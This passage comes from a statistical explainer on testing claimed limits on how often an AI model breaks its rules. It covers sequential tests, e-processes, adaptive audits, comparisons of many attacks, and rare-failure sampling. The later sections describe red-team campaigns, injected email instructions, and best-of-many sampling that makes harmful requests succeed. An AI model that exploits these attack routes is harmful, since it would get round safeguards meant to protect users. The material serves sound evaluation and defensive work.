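At a true violation rate of 3%, this design takes about 205 tasks on average. An evaluator who sees each result immediately can shorten the test by stopping as soon as the violations reach the number required at the next look. For example, if four violations by task 100 are enough to reject the bound and the fourth occurs at task 60, the test would reject at task 100 anyway, so stopping at task 60 adds no false alarms. This lowers the average to about 178 tasks, close to the average for Wald's test, with a maximum of 300.

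In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied group-sequential testing to AI benchmarks. They used records from the Open VLM Leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Their program added examples in batches of 100 and used Pocock's method to adjust for repeated checks of the results. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about a fifth of the examples.

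Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score. Running all 14,400 examples narrows the interval to about 1.35 points either way, while an interval of 1.5 points takes about half of them. In the experiment closest to testing a claimed bound, Arviv and colleagues discarded models scoring below 60 points and measured the rest to within two points. This took 30% of the examples, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold. They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them.

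Arviv and colleagues state that their method assumes independent observations, a number of looks fixed in advance, and an approximately normal test statistic. The last assumption is reasonable for benchmark scores near 60 but fails at a limit of 1%. With three looks and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, a tester using the normal version of Pocock's rule would declare the bound broken after three or more violations in the first 100 tasks. An assistant exactly at the limit would have that many violations 7.9% of the time, so the first look alone would exceed the 5% rate intended for all three looks combined.

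### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

Planned looks don't help if nobody knows in advance when testing will end. The developer may withdraw access, a client may pay for another thousand tasks, or the evaluator may see a borderline result and want to continue. An e-process keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen limit in all these cases.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is never negative. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) requires its expected value to be at most 1 at every stopping time when the null hypothesis holds. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the results so far. Wald's likelihood ratio is an example, and it meets this condition for every rate up to and including the 1% limit.

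If the true rate is p, the next task multiplies the ratio by p₁/p₀ with probability p and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) with probability 1 − p. The expected factor simplifies to

1 + (p₁ − p₀)(p − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀))

The factor is 1 when p = p₀ and below 1 for any lower p, because the denominator and p₁ − p₀ are both positive. So whatever the earlier results, the ratio's expected value after the next task is no higher than its current value. The expected value starts at 1, so it stays at most 1 however many tasks the evaluator runs. Mathematicians have proved that the same holds for any stopping rule.

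The test can also be understood as a series of bets at a casino. The evaluator starts with one dollar and, before each task, stakes about 2% of their current money on a violation. The casino pays 99 to 1, which is fair if violations have a probability of 1%. A violation then triples the money, and a clean task loses about 2% of it. These two multipliers are the factors of the likelihood ratio. If the developer's claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the evaluator can't expect a profit however they decide when to stop, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

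Ville's inequality says that if the claim holds, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the evaluator can reject the claim when the money reaches that amount. For example, let α be 0.05, and suppose the evaluator stops at $20 or after a fixed number of tasks, whichever comes first. If the claim holds, the expected final amount is at most $1. Reaching $20 in more than 5% of runs would by itself bring the average above $1, so the probability of reaching $20 is at most 5%. This is true for any number of tasks, so it also covers runs with no planned end.

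In the running example, the evaluator declares the bound broken when the evidence reaches 20. Suppose the assistant commits violations at tasks 30, 75, 110, 140, 165 and 180. The evidence falls to 0.55 over the first 29 tasks, then rises to 1.7 at the first violation. It falls again between violations, but reaches 2.0 after the second, 3.0 after the third, 5.0 after the fourth, 9.3 after the fifth and 20.9 after the sixth, when the evaluator can stop. The exact test would give a p-value of about 1% for six violations in a planned run of 180 tasks. The e-process only just rejects the claim at the 5% level because it also allows for every other point at which the evaluator could have stopped.

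Overshoot raises the average length at a true rate of 3% from the 228 tasks given by the earlier rough rule to about 260. It also lowers the false-alarm rate to about 3.5%. The evidence against an assistant with a true rate of 3% will eventually pass 20. Unlike Wald's two-sided test, this version never stops to accept the claim, so an assistant that meets the claimed bound could remain under test until the budget runs out.

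Fischer and Ramdas avoid some of the evidence wasted when a test overshoots its threshold. When the evidence stands at 10, a violation would raise it to 30, although 20 is enough to stop. The evaluator can instead count a violation as a doubling and reduce the evidence by only 1% after a clean task, rather than 2%. The expected factor at the limit is still about 1 (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.99). Their test never stops later than the original one, but the evaluator must fix α in advance.

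Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, compared the two ways of checking repeatedly in a simulated study of two groups with no real difference. With 100 looks, stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for the e-process they used. This confirms that the protection works, though the gap between 2.2% and the permitted 5% suggests that the test gave up some power.

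The false-alarm guarantee holds whenever the evaluator decides to stop, but it doesn't cover choosing which run to report. An evaluator who abandons a disappointing run, resets the evidence to 1 and tries again adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Continuing from the earlier value is valid, even for a different team. If one evaluator runs out of money with the evidence at 8, a second can continue on new tasks and needs to multiply it by only 2.5 to reach the threshold of 20.

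### Bets that adjust to the data

So far the evaluator has bet as if the true rate were 3%. A wrong guess doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but it can greatly reduce the test's power. If the true rate is 2%, the evidence from this bet takes about 1,700 tasks on average to reach 20, compared with about 830 for a bet designed for 2%. If the true rate is below about 1.8%, the evidence tends to shrink, so the evaluator may never detect an assistant whose violation rate is 1.5 times the limit.

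The simplest remedy is to put 50 cents on the bet designed for 2% and 50 cents on the bet designed for 3%, then add up the two accounts. The total is still an e-process, because an average of fair games is fair. At worst, one account contributes nothing and the other has to grow twice as much, which takes ln 2 divided by its log growth per task in extra tasks. At a true rate of 3%, this adds at most about 50 tasks. At 2%, the test takes at most about 1,000 tasks on average, well below the 1,700 needed with the bet designed for 3% alone.

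Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate the rate during the test, for example by using the first 100 tasks to set the stake on task 101. Given those results, the stake is fixed, so the expected factor for task 101 is still at most 1 if the claim holds. The evaluator just can't change a stake after seeing the outcome it applies to. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, choose stakes by the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that maximises the expected growth of the logarithm of the money. If the evaluator knew the true rate, this rule would give the likelihood-ratio bet.

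The evaluator can also estimate how far above 1% the violation rate is by running a separate betting game against every possible rate and keeping the rates against which the evidence is still below 20. These rates form a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval recalculated after each trial. With probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true rate. If the evaluator bets only that violations are more frequent than the rate being tested, the smallest remaining rate is a lower confidence bound that can be reported at any time.

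Testing can stop early if it uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to stay valid when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly. *CELEUS* (2026), which evaluates language models with e-processes, notes that an interval calculated for a fixed sample can lose its validity when the evaluator keeps updating it to decide when to stop. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to track the rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) across repeated responses to a prompt. It stops sampling once the whole interval lies on one side of a chosen limit.

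How the confidence sequence is constructed matters a lot when the limit is low. *Chance-Constrained Inference* builds on work by Howard and colleagues (2021) and uses a Hoeffding bound, which allows for the largest possible variance. That variance occurs at a rate of 50%, and at a rate of 3% the variance is almost nine times smaller. Even with a sample size fixed in advance, a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs about 3,745 tasks before an observed rate of 3% excludes a true rate of 1%. A version that remains valid whenever testing stops needs more. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas used betting games to develop confidence sequences that adapt to the variance in the data. Hsu and Shekhar report that these improve on Hoeffding-type sequences in both theory and experiments, although they generally have no simple formula for their width.

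The evaluator should publish the lower bound on the violation rate along with the raw rate at the moment of stopping. Albers points out that stopping on a striking result exaggerates the estimated effect, and this is true even for valid sequential tests. With a true rate of 3% and a bet designed for that rate, about half of the runs reach the stopping threshold of 20 within 182 tasks. All of those runs have an observed rate of at least 3.3%, and a run that stops after three violations in 17 tasks has an observed rate of 18%.

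### The price of stopping at any time

The table compares the designs for a limit of 1%. All of them keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and all except the last have about 80% power when the true rate is 3%. The averages assume that the evaluator sees each result immediately.

| Design | Average tasks at a true rate of 3% | Average tasks at a true rate of 1% | Most tasks possible | What the evaluator must fix in advance |
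|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven violations in 300 tasks, stopping at the seventh | 220 | 298 | 300 | Number of tasks |
| Four by task 100, six by 200 or seven by 300 | 178 | 294 | 300 | Deadlines and counts |
| Wald's test, thresholds 16 and 0.21 | 170 | 150 | No limit | The 3% alternative and both thresholds |
| E-process, with a budget of 385 tasks | 210 | 375 | 385, but the evaluator may extend it | α, and each bet before its task |
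| E-process, with no budget limit | 260 | Usually never stops | No limit | α, and each bet before its task |

If the evaluator has exactly 300 tasks, the fixed test catches an assistant with a 3% violation rate 80% of the time, and the e-process catches it 71% of the time. Because the e-process lets the evaluator stop or continue for any reason, it requires more evidence. At the 300th task, it requires nine violations, while the fixed test requires seven. To reach 80% power, the e-process needs a budget of about 385 tasks, or 28% more.

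An evaluator who already knows when the test will end gains nothing from the extra tasks an e-process needs. For a simple limit on a rate and a firm budget, the design with three deadlines needs fewer tasks on average than the e-process and has a lower maximum number of tasks. Wald's test is better if the assistant may well be within its limit, because only its lower threshold lets the evaluator finish early in that case. It suits evaluators who can tolerate an occasional very long run.

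A fixed test is also better when the evaluator can run all the tasks in parallel, so that stopping early saves no time, or when the evaluator wants a precise estimate of the rate as well as a verdict. Fixed tests are also easier to reproduce. Arviv and colleagues note that a sequential test can stop at a different point when someone repeats it, because the stopping point depends on the results.

Sequential testing is most useful when each trial is expensive and the breach might be large. If the assistant's true rate were 10%, the e-process designed for 3% would need about 40 tasks on average. An evaluator who commissioned a single batch of 300 tasks would pay for about 260 more than that.

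## What can be concluded when the evaluator searches for failures?

In the designs so far, every trial is a random draw from the population in the claim. Testers often instead try several kinds of task, notice where the assistant misbehaves, and then try more tasks of that kind. This adaptive evaluation finds faults quickly, but the results no longer describe the average task, so they are evidence about different claims.

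### What difficult inputs can refute

In the earlier payments example, the assistant misbehaves in 10% of payment tasks, but its average rate across all tasks is within the claimed 1%. An evaluator who notices the pattern and runs 300 payment tasks will see about 30 violations. Treating those tasks as a sample of all tasks would give a p-value close to zero, even though the claim is true.

Thirty violations in 300 tasks show that the rate for payments is above about 7%. Since payments are 5% of the work, they alone bring the average to at least about 0.4%. Refuting the claimed 1% average from payments alone would require showing that their rate exceeds 20%. An evaluator can learn more from deliberately uneven sampling by recording each task's chance of being selected and reweighting the results.

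Difficult inputs are better suited to testing the worst-case claims described earlier, such as a limit of 1% in every category of task or a claim that the assistant never misbehaves. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour as an "existence proof", which doesn't require a success rate.

### Two null hypotheses for one audit

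In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what an evaluator can test while choosing the inputs and the stopping point during the audit. They score each response as 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. For a subgroup S of inputs, μ(S) is its share of the population and V(S) is its average score. The evaluator fixes a minimum share ε and a score threshold q, and a subgroup is failing if μ(S) ≥ ε and V(S) < q.

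The first hypothesis, which they call the model's null, is that no failing subgroup exists:

V(S) ≥ q for every S with μ(S) ≥ ε

With ε = 5% and q = 99%, the claim is that the violation rate is at most 1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of tasks. The whole population is one of those subgroups, so the claim is stricter than a 1% limit on the average rate. Refuting it therefore doesn't show that the average rate exceeds 1%.

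The claim may be stricter than a developer intends, because "every subgroup" includes ones nobody could describe in advance. Suppose the assistant always violates its rules on a particular 0.2% of tasks and never on the others. Combining those tasks with enough others to make up 5% of the population gives a subgroup with a violation rate of 4%. A developer making such a claim should name the subgroups it covers, for example by type of task.

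In each round of the audit, the evaluator uses the results so far to choose a subgroup, draws one input at random from it, scores the response and updates an e-process. The previous section showed that the expected factor for the next trial is at most 1 whenever that trial's violation probability is within the limit. Under the model's null, the violation probability is within the limit whichever subgroup the evaluator chooses, so switching between subgroups does not raise the false-alarm rate.

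The evaluator must draw at random within the subgroup. Suppose a category has a violation rate of 0.5%, all of it from one kind of prompt. An evaluator who picks that kind of prompt by hand three times will see three violations. The bet designed for a 3% rate then multiplies the evidence by 27, which is enough to declare a breach even though the category is within its limit.

A single hand-written prompt therefore doesn't refute the claim, even if it repeatedly causes violations. Nine violations in ten attempts would show that the assistant misbehaves on that prompt more than 60% of the time, but the prompt may make up a negligible share of real tasks. The same problem arises when a language model generates the inputs. Zhou and colleagues advise describing such an audit in terms of the generator's distribution, because a failing subgroup found there may make up less than ε of real use.

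They test four e-processes, which differ in two respects:

| | Failure rate assumed in advance | Failure rate estimated from earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| One bet running from the first trial | LR | LR-UI |
| Money divided among possible starting points | SR-LR | SR-LR-UI |

LR is the likelihood ratio from the previous section. Here it compares an accuracy of q − δ with an accuracy of q, where δ is a gap fixed in advance. LR-UI replaces q − δ with an accuracy estimated only from earlier results.

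The SR versions, named after the statisticians Shiryaev and Roberts, allow for the time an evaluator needs to find a failing subgroup. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the bet is designed for a subgroup at 60%. An error multiplies the money by 2.7, and a correct answer reduces it by 29%. If the evaluator starts in a subgroup that meets the threshold and sees ten correct answers in a row, one dollar shrinks to three cents. If the evaluator had instead divided the dollar equally among 20 bets, one starting at each of the first 20 trials, half of it would still be untouched. The sum of the bets is a valid e-process if the evaluator fixes the division in advance.

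### What it means to pass such an audit

If the evidence never reaches 1/α, the system may be sound, or the evaluator may have searched badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, the auditor's null, which states that the search strategy will choose only failing subgroups from trial m onward. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

No anytime-valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before trial m. Suppose one strategy chooses sound subgroups throughout, so the auditor's null is false. A second strategy makes the same choices before trial m but chooses only failing subgroups afterwards, so the null is true. The data before trial m have the same distribution in both cases, so any test is equally likely to reject by then. A valid test rejects with probability at most α in the second case, so its power before trial m in the first is also at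 most α, no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time when α = 0.05.

The test of the auditor's null therefore starts at trial m. Its likelihood ratio goes in the opposite direction, growing when the chosen subgroups score above q. The evaluator can run both tests at level α without a correction, because the two nulls can't both be true. If the strategy ends up choosing only failing subgroups, a failing subgroup exists and the model's null is false.

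However, a pass is a much weaker finding than a breach, because both nulls can be false. A strategy that alternates between payments and calendar tasks never settles on failing subgroups, so the assistant can pass the audit even though its rate for payments is far over the limit. In the version that Zhou and colleagues test from trial m onwards, the auditor's null is false if even one later choice is a sound subgroup.

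The paper's main theorem describes when a pass would mean more. A strategy is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing subgroup exists, the accuracy of the subgroups it selects eventually settles below q. With such a strategy, exactly one of the two nulls is true in the limit as m grows. In one direction, the failing subgroup that the strategy selects is a counterexample to the model's null. The other direction follows almost directly from the definition. Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict scores can meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't give the number of trials that a strategy needs. An audit of a few hundred trials can therefore refute the model's null, but the theorem doesn't justify using it to certify the system.

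### How the audits performed

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. They kept 448 questions but simulated the scores, marking each answer right or wrong with a chosen probability. The threshold was 85%. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least that high, while accuracy in chemistry depended on the setting:

| Setting | Accuracy in chemistry | Does a failing subgroup exist? |
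|---|---|---|
| Large drop | 25–40% | Yes |
| Medium drop | 50–75% | Yes |
| Small drop | 60–77% | Yes |
| No drop | 92–96% | No |

The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a small set of neural networks after each answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It then sampled from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, or explored more widely if none of its predictions for such a group fell below the threshold. Each audit used up to 250 questions, with m = 40, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times.

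Among the adaptive methods, SR-LR-UI detected the failing subgroup most often. Adaptive auditing did much better than sampling evenly across known subgroups or using a model trained beforehand. Under those two fixed strategies, the system often passed even though its performance on chemistry was below the threshold. An auditor who knew the failing subgroup from the start could finish in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

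In 100 replicates with no failing subgroup, no method reported one. That is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%, and chemistry accuracy was well above the threshold in those replicates, so the proof is better evidence for the 5% guarantee than the simulation is. The failing subgroup was also easy to find, because chemistry made up 187 of the 448 questions. With the large drop in chemistry accuracy, overall accuracy was therefore at most 75%, and a random sample of all questions could also have refuted an 85% claim.

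The second experiment is closer to a case where only a search can reveal the breach. Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems or substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use.

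With a threshold of 83%, the system meets a claim about its average, but 11 of the 28 categories fall below the threshold. Each category has only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum for a subgroup, so a failing subgroup has to include at least two categories. The two worst categories together have an accuracy of about 63%.

In 40 replicates of up to 400 comparisons each, SR-LR-UI again had the highest power of the adaptive methods. The auditor received no list of weak categories but learned to sample them more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). Taken literally, the null hypothesis was false before the audit began, because the 12% of comparisons with errors form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the methods find a pattern in the errors.

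### Reporting the best of fifty attacks

The evaluator may also search among attacks, such as different ways of wording a malicious instruction in an email the assistant reads. Suppose the developer claims that, under each of 50 listed attacks, the assistant takes a prohibited action in at most 1% of tasks. The evaluator runs 300 tasks with each attack, then reports the attack with the most violations as though it were the only one tested.

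The exact test for 300 tasks requires seven violations and has a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. If the assistant is exactly at the limit under all 50 attacks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attack reaches seven violations is

1 − (1 − 0.033)^50 = 81%

The best attack typically appears to succeed in at least 2.3% of tasks, although its true rate is 1%.

The simplest remedy is to test on fresh data. The evaluator uses the first 15,000 tasks only to choose an attack, then runs that attack on 300 new tasks and applies the ordinary test. Because the attack is chosen before the new outcomes exist, the false-alarm rate returns to 3.3%. The new sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the attack's success rate. Privacy audits use data splitting for the same purpose.

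The Bonferroni correction uses the original data but divides α by the number of attacks, so each of the 50 tests is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the individual chances, 5%, even if the attacks are similar. With 300 tasks, the correction raises the number of violations required from 7 to 11.

The third remedy uses e-values, which are single measures of evidence such as the value of an e-process when testing stops. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, point out that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. They prove that if a method of combining e-values into a single e-value treats them all alike and gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large. For 50 attacks, the average reaches 20 when the e-values add up to 1,000.

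The table compares the remedies when one attack has a true success rate of 3% and the other 49 are at 1%.

| Method | Violations needed | Chance of catching the 3% attack | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | 7 in 300 new tasks | 53% | 15,300 |
| Bonferroni | 11 in the original 300 | 29% | 15,000 |
| Averaging e-values | About 12 in the original 300 | About 20% | 15,000 |

Testing on fresh data works best here because the evaluator can use the ordinary threshold for the chosen attack. Its main weakness is that the first stage picks the right attack only two-thirds of the time. Doubling the fresh sample to 600 tasks raises the chance of success to about 65%, but beyond that the evaluator gains more by retesting several of the leading attacks, with a correction for their number, than by enlarging the sample further. With Bonferroni, the evaluator would need about 640 tasks per attack,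 or 32,000 in total, to reach 80% power.

Averaging looks weakest in this comparison because every attack gets the same fixed number of tasks, but it lets the evaluator abandon attacks that aren't working and use the remaining tasks on the promising ones. If the other e-values have shrunk to almost nothing, the 3% attack's e-value has to reach 1,000 by itself, which takes about 560 tasks on average. Averaging also combines evidence from several moderately successful attacks, whereas Bonferroni requires one of them to pass a strict threshold alone.

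All of this assumes that the evaluator reports every attack tried. An evaluator who tests 50 attacks but corrects only for the ten that looked interesting has a false-alarm rate well above 5%, and readers can't detect this from the published results.

### When a whole campaign is one trial

Kaur's rule of counting a whole red-team campaign as one trial suits some claims but not others. It suits a developer's claim that at most 1% of campaigns succeed, because an expert who sends 100 probes in one campaign has sampled only one campaign.

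As with repeated attempts at one restricted query, the limit depends on whether the unit is a single probe or a whole campaign. If each probe had an independent 1% chance of success, 63% of 100-probe campaigns would succeed. Keeping the campaign rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% per probe. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar calculation for a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. The first method made 392 attempts at each harmful request, and a scoring program picked the most promising response. The second method's rate was based on one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

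They also tested repetition alone by sending unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an early open model from Meta, and sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more varied. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, though with a different grader. An evaluator who reports a campaign's success rate therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker had.

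Counting probes as trials can also hide a breach. Suppose an evaluator plans a single campaign of 100 probes, and the expert succeeds with three of them. If the evaluator treats the probes as 100 independent trials against a 1% limit, the p-value is 7.9% and the test does not refute the claim. The correct count is one success in one campaign. This result has a probability of at most 1% if the claim is true, so it refutes the claim.

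It is just as easy to make the opposite error and read too much into repeated failures. Suppose the claim is about ordinary tasks, and an expert finds a trick that works and uses it nine more times. The expert's ten successes come from a single discovery and give little information about how often the system fails on ordinary tasks.

A few campaigns can be enough if attackers succeed often. One success in five planned campaigns refutes a 1% limit, with a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and 83% power if the true success rate is 30%. If the true rate is 10%, the evaluator needs 29 campaigns, with at least two successes to refute the limit. A true rate of 3% requires 301 campaigns, with at least seven successes. At 100 probes per campaign, that is about 30,000 probes.

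These figures hold only if the campaigns are drawn independently from a specified population. Five campaigns by one expert who keeps improving the same method don't meet this requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a written threat model that defines success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and conditions such as attackers' resources and information.

If the claim is instead that no prompt has more than a 1% chance of success, each probe counts as a trial. Under that claim, the chance is at most 1% for any prompt the expert might choose, so all 100 probes are valid bets in an e-process, even though the expert chooses each one based on the previous replies.

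### Reusing the same test tasks

Evaluators often reuse one fixed set of tasks, revising an attack after each run. This makes the selection problem more serious, because later attacks depend on earlier results and the evaluator can't list them in advance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how badly this can mislead. They generated random labels and 10,000 random variables unrelated to them. An imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000 for checking. The analyst kept variables that appeared to predict the labels in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that looked strongest in training. The classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The standard error for 10,000 fresh examples would be half a percentage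 point, so by an ordinary test the result would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the classifier beat chance.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the answers on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

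The method allows many adaptive questions, but the proven guarantee requires very large samples. For m questions, a budget of B, an error of at most τ and a failure probability of β, the required holdout size is of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × B

or, for large budgets, grows with roughly the square root of B instead. With the constants from the proof, 50 questions, a budget of 1, an error of one percentage point and β = 5% would require about 127 million examples. Fifty questions fixed in advance would need about 38,000 by a standard bound. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their experiment than in their proof, and with those settings Thresholdout did prevent the false 63%.

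*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a different error bound for Thresholdout, but it is never smaller than the threshold divided by √β. With the four-point threshold from the experiment and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 18 percentage points. That is far too wide for testing a limit of 1%, so an evaluator who can generate new tasks should use those instead of Thresholdout.

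Restricting the feedback is more practical when new tasks are scarce. Suppose a third party keeps the 300 test tasks secret, runs each attack the evaluator submits, and replies only "refuted" or "not refuted". Every reply before the first "refuted" is the same, so the attacks the evaluator would submit up to that point form a fixed list. Bonferroni correction for 50 attacks is therefore enough, with 11 violations required as before. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting argument for their second algorithm, SparseValidate.

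The argument fails if the third party also reveals the number of violations. If each attack has ten possible counts, two attacks have 100 possible histories, and each history might lead to a different third attack. A correction that covers every possible history soon becomes too strict to use.

### Searching for one option over the limit

When an evaluator has 50 attacks to choose from, running the same number of tasks with each is wasteful. Research on multi-armed bandits studies how to divide trials among options whose average results are unknown. Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, study the version relevant here, deciding whether any option's average exceeds a limit. Their motivating example is a cancer scan in which each measurement takes seconds and one bad region is enough for a diagnosis.

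They set two thresholds with a gap between them. In the running example, the procedure has to answer "yes" with probability at least 95% if some attack succeeds at least 3% of the time, and "no" with the same probability if every attack is below 1%. One bad option is enough for "yes", but "no" requires clearing them all. With an error probability of δ, the average number of trials must exceed

- (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / D(p₁‖1%) if the worst option has a rate p₁ of at least 3%
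- the sum over all options of (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / D(pᵢ‖3%) if every option's rate pᵢ is below 1%

D is the relative entropy from the section on fixed samples. For an attack with a rate of 3%, the first bound is about 200 tasks. For 50 attacks just below 1%, the second is about 14,400 tasks. If the evaluator tries the right attack early, refuting the claim can therefore take about 1/70 as many tasks as clearing the assistant.

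The bound of 200 tasks leaves out most of the cost of finding that attack. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, study a closely related problem in which the procedure must also name an option above the limit. They show that the number of trials depends on two terms, one for proving that an option is over the limit and one for finding it. If j of K options are above the limit by the same margin Δ and the rest are exactly at it, the two terms are of the order of

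ln(1/δ)/Δ² and K/(jΔ²)

With δ = 5% and one successful attack among 50, the search term is about 17 times as large as the proof term. If ten of the 50 succeed, it is less than twice as large. These ratios are rough, because the theory leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Li and Cheung also prove their lower bound only for error probabilities below one in 100 million.

The algorithm from Tabata and colleagues favours options that look bad so far. It drops an option once its upper confidence bound falls below the higher threshold, and answers "yes" once any option's lower confidence bound reaches the lower threshold. Only the lower bounds need a correction for the number of options, because any of the 50 attacks could cause a false alarm, whereas the algorithm misses a breach only if it wrongly drops the attacks that are over the limit.

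The algorithm uses Hoeffding-type confidence bounds, which need more trials than necessary at low rates, as discussed in the previous section. With 50 attacks and thresholds of 1% and 3%, it would need about 23,000 tasks with an attack that succeeds 3% of the time before declaring a breach. An evaluator can keep the algorithm's rule for choosing the next attack but replace its stopping rule with one based on averaged e-values, which needs about 560 tasks with the same 3% attack. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it applies to any rule that chooses the next attack from past results.

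## How can rare failures be measured with fewer trials?

If an evaluator suspects that failures cluster in one kind of task, they can use those tasks to test a claim about the average failure rate, provided they know how often such tasks occur in real use. When failures are rare but concentrated, this can cut the number of trials needed nearly a hundredfold.

### Testing the average through one risky class

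Suppose the developer claims that the assistant takes a prohibited action in at most 0.1% of tasks. In real use, 1% of tasks involve a request to change a supplier's bank details. The assistant takes a prohibited action in 27% of those tasks and in 0.03% of all others, so its average rate is about 0.3%, three times the limit. An evaluator who draws tasks at random needs about 3,000 of them to detect this with 80% power.

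Only about 30 of the 3,000 tasks would involve bank details, but they would produce about nine-tenths of the violations. Because these tasks make up 1% of use, a violation rate above 10% among them is enough to push the overall average above 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore draw only bank-detail tasks and test whether their violation rate exceeds 10%. The exact test needs 32 tasks, and seven or more violations refute the claim. Its false-alarm rate is 3.6% and its power is 80%.

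To see why this is valid, let w be the class's share of use, r its violation rate and s the rate in all other tasks. The average rate is

p = w r + (1 − w) s ≥ w r

Violations elsewhere can only add to the average, so the evaluator doesn't need to know s. Seven violations in 32 tasks give a lower confidence bound of 10.7% on r, which puts the average above 0.107%. The 32 tasks must be drawn at random from the bank-detail tasks that users send. If the evaluator found the class by searching, they must also be tasks that weren't used in the search.

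The argument depends heavily on w. If bank-detail tasks made up only 0.5% of use, their violation rate would have to exceed 20%, and seven violations in 32 tasks would not be enough to show that the average exceeds the bound. An evaluator who doesn't know the share can estimate it from usage records without running the assistant or scoring anything. Suppose 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen records involve bank details. The evaluator can allot half of the 5% false-alarm rate to estimating the share and half to testing the class's violation rate. The share is then at least 0.81% with 97.5% confidence, so the test has to show, at the stricter 2.5% level, that the class's violation rate exceeds about 12.3%. That takes a little under 60 tasks, still about one-fiftieth of the random sample.

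The standard way to divide trials when estimating the average is Neyman allocation, which gives each class a number of trials proportional to its share of use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In this example, it would put about a fifth of the trials in the bank-detail class and reduce the variance of the estimate to about a sixth of what random sampling would give. An evaluator who only wants to refute the claim does better to put all the trials in the risky class.

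### Correcting an uneven sample with weights

Often the evaluator has no single class in mind, only a rough idea of which tasks are riskier. Importance sampling draws the riskier tasks more often and then corrects for this with weights. Let f(x) be the probability of task x in real use, g(x) the probability with which the evaluator draws it, and y the outcome, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The distribution g is called the proposal. After n draws, the estimate of the violation rate is

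p̂ = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)) yᵢ

Each violation is weighted by f(x)/g(x), where f(x) is the chance that users send task x and g(x) is the chance that the evaluator draws it. If the evaluator draws a task ten times as often as users send it, a violation on that task counts as one-tenth of a violation. If v(x) is the chance that task x ends in a violation, then x contributes g(x) × f(x)/g(x) × v(x) = f(x)v(x) to the expected value of one draw. These contributions add up to the true rate p, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the evaluator has some chance of drawing every task that can end in a violation.

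Its variance is

(1/n) [Σ f(x)² v(x)/g(x) − p²]

In the running example, suppose half of the draws come from the bank-detail class and half from all other tasks. A violation in the class then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one outside it has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The variance of the estimate is about a fifth of that from random sampling. Most of the remaining variance comes from the rare violations outside the class, each of which moves the estimate 99 times as much as one inside it.

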